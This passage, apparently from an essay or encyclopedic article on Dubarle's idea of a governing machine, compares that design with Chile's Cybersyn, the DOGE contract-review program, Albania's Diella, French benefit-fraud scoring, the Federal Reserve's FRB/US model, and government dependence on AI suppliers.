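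In a 2017 article, Moatti departed from the usual choice of quotation by discussing Dubarle's requirement that the machine think in probabilities. This brings back a technical part of the argument, but one about how the machine reasons rather than how people respond to it.

### Chile's attempt

In 2010, Philippe Rivière used the phrase in writing about Salvador Allende's Chile. Allende's socialist government had nationalised much of the country's industry, and in 1971 it asked the British cyberneticist Stafford Beer to help manage it. Beer's project, Cybersyn, collected factories' figures on production, supplies and absenteeism by telex and analysed them on a computer in Santiago. The software used probabilities to assess whether an unusual figure was a passing fluctuation or the start of a real change. If it detected a real change, it alerted the factory first, and higher managers were told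 only if the factory had not solved the problem within an agreed time.

Cybersyn's first step, collecting information on production, closely matches Dubarle's. But Cybersyn then relied on feedback, which Dubarle had left out, and gave the people nearest to a problem the first chance to correct it. Beer's team also worked on a simulation of the whole economy, which would have been closer to a forecast of policy, but the government never used it to run the country.

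In October 1972 lorry owners went on strike against Allende. The government used the telex network to learn where supplies were short and which roads were open, so it could direct the lorries it still had. The network helped the government survive the strike but could not make the owners drive. They had formed a coalition outside the plan, and better information did not give the government a credible way to ruin them. A military coup ended the project in September 1973.

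### Do present systems fit the design?

In December 2025 Marius Bertolucci opened an article on rule by algorithm and the US Department of Government Efficiency with a quotation from Dubarle. President Trump had created the department that January to cut federal spending and staff, and Elon Musk was its best-known figure. Le Grand Continent's *Le DOGE d'Elon Musk a cessé d'exister* (2025) reported on 24 November that the department had ceased to exist, eight months earlier than planned.

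Dubarle's design required a forecast of how people would behave, a choice of policy that allowed for their responses, and a single coordinator. The department's best-documented use of AI had none of these. In June 2025 ProPublica described a program that a department engineer had written to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. A language model read roughly the first 10,000 characters of each contract and marked it as "munchable" or not. The model sometimes valued small contracts at $34 million. The program did not estimate what would happen to a hospital that lost a service, or how staff and suppliers would respond. Its users had decided to make cuts before they ran it.

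In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, seemed to take the famous sentence literally when he put a computer-generated character called Diella in charge of public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. The machine was supposed to make up for politicians' dishonesty, however, rather than their poor foresight. Comparing bids by stated criteria is a well-defined problem, much like running Dubarle's postal-cheque office, and does not require forecasting how a whole society will behave.

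Other systems do forecast. From about 2010, the French family benefits fund scored households from 0 to 1 on the risk that it was overpaying them, and used the scores to choose whom to investigate. The campaign group La Quadrature du Net obtained older versions of the code and published its analysis in 2023. Low income and unemployment both raised the score. The fund had been unwilling to reveal the current criteria because people might use them to prepare fraudulent claims.

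That reason is a modest version of Dubarle's first condition, since the forecasts stay accurate partly because the people concerned don't know how the fund makes them. But an honest claimant who doesn't know the criteria can't point out that one of them is unfair, so secrecy also makes it harder for the fund to discover its own mistakes. The score is still far from Dubarle's design because it only selects people to check, while people still set benefit policy.

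The best match is probably a central bank, which hardly anyone calls a governing machine. Staff at the US Federal Reserve collect figures on production, prices and employment. Since 1996 they have used a model called FRB/US, which includes estimates of how households and firms respond to interest rates. They can compare the likely results of different policies and search for the path of interest rates with the smallest loss. In a common version, the loss in each quarter is

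(inflation − 2)² + (unemployment gap)² + (change in interest rate)²

where the unemployment gap is the distance from the rate that the economy can sustain. Suppose two policies leave the interest rate unchanged. One gives 3 per cent inflation and no unemployment gap, for a loss of 1. The other gives 2.5 per cent inflation and a gap of one point, for a loss of 1.25, so the program prefers the first. If inflation counts double, the losses become 2 and 1.5, and it prefers the second. People choose these weights, and the committee that sets interest rates can ignore the result.

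Staff can partly address Dubarle's objection about forecasts by running the model on the assumption that people expect what it predicts, which makes the forecast self-consistent. The assumption may be wrong, but it at least includes the public's reaction. Central banks also publish their forecasts and explain their plans because they hope that a better-informed public will react more steadily. This is the opposite of Dubarle's first condition. Central banks come closer to his second condition, because legislatures have given a few unelected officials special authority for the sake of stability, though they limit that authority by law and can revoke it.

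The Federal Reserve is far from being the sole coordinator, since Congress decides taxes and spending and firms set their own prices. To build Dubarle's machine, a government would have to combine such forecasts with the files that Kalfon worried about and the power to grant or refuse what people need. In March 2025 the president ordered American agencies to share unclassified records, reviving much of the National Data Center proposal from sixty years earlier. Sharing records does not coordinate anything by itself, since each agency may still use them for its own purposes.

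A government may also depend on the companies that supply its machines. A ministry that can't change its benefit rules until a contractor rewrites the software needs that contractor's cooperation as much as Dubarle's baker needs flour. In *Gouverner avec l'IA*, Régis, Martin-Bariteau and Adams argue that the results of AI in government depend less on the technology's complexity than on institutions' skills, accountability and bargaining power with suppliers. They recommend that public bodies buy AI systems together to strengthen their position.
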